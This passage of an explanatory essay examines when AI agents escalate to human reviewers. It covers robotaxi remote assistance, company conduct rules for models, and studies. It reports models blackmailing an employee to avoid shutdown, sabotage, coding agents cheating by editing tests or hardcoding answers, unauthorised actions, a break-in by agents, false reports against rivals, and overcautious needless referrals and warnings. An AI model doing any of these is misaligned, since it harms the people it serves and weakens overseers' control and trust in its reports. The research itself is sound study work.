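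A lower threshold also needs care when mistakes can kill. Suppose a car estimates a 99.9% chance of crossing safely, and a collision would cost $1 million. Crossing without confirmation has an expected cost of $1,000. On a quiet day, waiting a few seconds for confirmation costs perhaps $1, so the car should wait. If waiting would block an ambulance, at a cost of $10,000, the car should cross. But if the chance of crossing safely is only 95%, the expected cost of crossing is $50,000, so the car should wait or find another way out, however long the queue is. Out-of-scope cases, such as the refund agent's day-34 return, still have to wait for a person.

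Companies can also match the number of cars to the number of reviewers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey's office that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer cars, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre if necessary. Offering fewer cars reduces requests without making any car less cautious, but passengers get fewer rides.

### Mistakes by reviewers

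Human reviewers make mistakes, although Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such mistake in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a query to a remote agent about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

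The car needed to make this referral and did, so it would count as a success under referral recall, one of the measures used for the refund agent, even though the outcome was illegal and dangerous. Waymo says its cars can reject advice from staff, but this one followed the wrong answer.

The investigation is still open, and its preliminary report doesn't mention the agent's workload, so the case isn't evidence that busy reviewers are less careful. That possibility is still worth testing. In the invented queue, reviewers who spent 15 seconds on each request instead of 30 could clear 80 a minute, which would prevent a backlog. But if their error rate rose from 1% to 3%, they would give 1.8 wrong answers a minute instead of 0.6. Waymo wrote in its letter that it measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and samples their work for quality checks.

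Overall accuracy may not reveal a careless reviewer. If the right answer is "yes" in 99 of 100 requests, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. A company could instead mix in recorded cases where the right answer is "no" and compare the share that reviewers catch at quiet and busy times. These tests should use spare capacity or a simulated surge, because extra cases during a real surge would lengthen the queue.

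## Company rules for models: strict procedure or judgement

The rules for Utah's prescription system and Waymo's cars each cover one job. AI companies also write conduct documents for general-purpose models, which other businesses use to build refund agents, coding assistants and other products. The AI companies can't foresee all those jobs, so they have to state in general terms what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation or something blocks its task. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have published different answers.

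### Three answers

The strictest company rules are in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for the company's own models. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants the 37-page document to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, and it ranks human control above finishing the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it. Escalation would also require someone to receive the case after the model fails the task.

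Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on the model's judgement. It compares Claude to "experienced senior professionals", whom people trust to work without "rigid checklists". It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, for especially dangerous acts such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also limits Claude's discretion when an obstacle blocks a task, and would much rather Claude report that it can't do the task as specified than get round a safeguard.

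OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) falls between strict procedure and judgement. An agent may act on its own within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects the agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects" where instructions leave gaps. If instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user conflict, a "chain of command" determines which applies.

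All three approaches should lead to a referral for the kettle that a customer wants to return on day 34, because the shop has set a limit that the customer can't lift. The approaches differ more when nobody has written a rule. Suppose the shop owes a customer $90 for a return on day 12, but the refund tool rejects the payment with an unexplained error. The agent discovers that two payments of $45 would go through.

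Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should probably give up on the refund, since splitting it could bypass a control. An agent following OpenAI's approach would have to ask unless the agreed scope allowed split payments. Claude would have to judge whether the error was a fault or a safeguard, such as a fraud check. If it was clearly a fault, splitting the payment and telling the shop might be reasonable. An employee could find out which it was, so referring this case is little trouble, but it would be far more trouble if the tool failed on every tenth refund.

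### The case for strict rules

Anthropic concedes part of this case in *Claude's new constitution*, writing that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". If the refund agent could make reasonable exceptions, an auditor would have to decide whether each one was reasonable instead of just comparing the agent's log with the limits. Auditors might disagree about this as often as Utah's physicians did.

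Relying on judgement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. *From compliance to comprehension*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that terms such as "broadly safe" don't specify where the threshold lies or who is accountable. But the legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that Claude's constitution does give concrete help with decisions, including definitions, examples and a ranking of priorities, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

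Strict rules are also harder to argue with. Suppose the shop lets its agent accept late returns whenever it is confident that an employee would agree, and the agent accurately estimates a 97% chance of that for the customer who was in hospital. Once customers learn that this story works, more of those who tell it will be lying, and the estimate will be too high. A fixed limit gives customers no reason to invent a story.

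The most important argument for strict procedure is that a rule can work even if the model's values are wrong. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable failures to models that have harmful values, too little knowledge of their situation, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. An agent that decides for itself when to escalate needs sound values, knowledge and wisdom. If training gave it a harmful aim, that aim could also affect whether it asks a person to check its work.

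But this last argument fully holds only when a program enforces the rule. A model that has only read a rule can still break it, as GPT-5.5 did when it dismissed an employee without authorisation. A model may also have to interpret a rule before obeying it, as the airline's conflicting clauses on basic economy fares showed. Microsoft's rule would make violations easier to identify, but it can't prevent them unless software blocks the action.

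### The case against a trained reflex

Anthropic's first objection to rules is that the people who write them can't anticipate every situation, so a model that follows them rigidly will sometimes do harm. Its second is that training a model on a rule can also affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

The constitution gives the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. This is often good advice, but it is useless to someone who already sees a therapist and only wants help planning a difficult phone call to a sibling. Training would still reward the model for giving it. The model could conclude from many such cases that it is the kind of system that protects itself instead of helping the person. It might then add needless warnings, avoid hard questions or withhold useful information on subjects the rule doesn't cover.

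An agent trained to escalate could also learn to put avoiding blame ahead of helping the customer. If its developer penalises every wrong refund but no needless referral, the agent is always safe referring a case, even if the customer then waits two days. It may refer claims for damaged goods that it could easily assess, or write notes that defend its decision but don't tell the reviewer what the customer needs.

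This objection is strongest against training that rewards referral in itself, and weaker against a limit whose purpose the agent understands. The professional-help rule is harmful because it applies even where the advice doesn't serve the person, whereas a referral on day 34 usually does serve the customer, since only an employee can grant the exception. The developer can also teach the reason along with the rule: the shop wants a person to be responsible for exceptions, and the note should help that person decide. Penalising needless referrals, as the cost calculation for the refund agent does, removes the incentive to refer everything.

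The constitution's example is only an argument, and it would take experiments to show whether a model really draws such broad lessons from a narrow rule.

### Training with reasons

The closest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used three fictional dilemmas of the kind Anthropic had introduced in *Agentic misalignment*. In each, an agent has a strong goal and a harmful way to achieve it. In one, the agent learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs.

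The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then added a prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, generated new responses, and removed the prompt before training. The actions in the two sets of examples were equally good, but the second set contained better reasons for them.

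A third set contained no dilemmas for the assistant at all. Instead, a user faced one and asked for advice.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
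| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the final step of preparation to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model still made harmful choices in 19% of runs.

The model trained on the advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on such audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

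This is good evidence that examples with reasons can teach more than examples of correct actions alone. It is only indirect evidence about escalation, because none of the tests measured whether an agent referred the right cases. Blackmail is wrong even if someone approves it, but a refund on day 34 is wrong only because the agent lacks permission to give it, and the agent couldn't work out through ethical reasoning that the limit is 30 days rather than 40.

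The most effective added prompt in the experiment also combined judgement with obedience, though the debate between the companies might suggest that the two are opposed. It told the model to oppose breaking established guidelines, to argue openly against rules it found unjust, and to keep "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The successful examples thus gave reasons for deferring to people. A developer could write the same kind of examples for referrals, with the agent explaining why an employee should decide on an exception.

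Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a model's weakness to one trick. Learning the limits of a four-action menu is arguably a narrow problem too, so a shop could reasonably train its agent on late returns and split payments. The shop should then test the agent on out-of-scope requests unlike any in training, because an agent that handles familiar requests well may still fail on new ones.

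When coding agents were trained to ask questions, the behavior carried over only partly from one type of task to another. Similarly, a shop's agent that learned to escalate unusual refunds might not escalate an unusual request once the shop gave it a new tool.

The effects of narrow training sometimes spread to other tasks. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, cites work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings. The fear that a referral rule turns a model into one that mainly protects itself would be weaker if the habit stayed confined to refund requests. But developers can't yet reliably predict which habits will spread, so they need to measure over-referral outside the cases they trained on.

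### Giving a conflicted agent somewhere to report

Besides training the model, a company can change the agent's situation by giving it an acceptable option when its goal conflicts with its rules. In 2025, Gomez gave ten models in the blackmail scenario a channel for escalating the problem. Harmful actions fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%, and Gomez reports that models which escalated almost never went on to do harm. These results come from one fictional scenario.

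The 2026 study tested whether the same idea would stop coding agents from cheating. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, such as tests that rejected valid solutions. An agent could cheat by copying expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some a written policy that prohibited both forms of cheating, and some both. Each version had 360 runs.

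| Version | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

A single sentence in the prompt against cheating was less effective than the policy, lowering the cheating rate only to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't simply using the tool to give up.

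The prohibition did more than the tool alone, which favours clear rules. But the rule worked best when the agent also had another option. Any instruction that only tells a model to fail rules out the workaround but leaves the agent with an unfinished task and nobody to tell. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes, according to Gomez. It proposed rewarding agents in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

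The agents often noticed a fault without reporting it. Across all versions of the experiment, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12%. The airline agents also did not always tell customers about mistakes they had recognised. A dedicated tool made reporting more common, but agents that had it filed reports in only 154 of 720 runs (21%).

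Of those 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault, but this is weaker evidence against over-referral than it seems, because every problem given to agents with the tool was faulty. Gomez also had nine problems with sound tests, but ran them with neither the tool nor the policy. Running them with both would show how often agents report faults that don't exist. The prompts also told agents that escalating was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the benefit may have come from that instruction rather than the tool.

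An agent with harmful aims could also misuse such a channel. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. A company whose agents can report one another would therefore have to check each accusation against the logs before acting on it, which adds to the work each referral requires.
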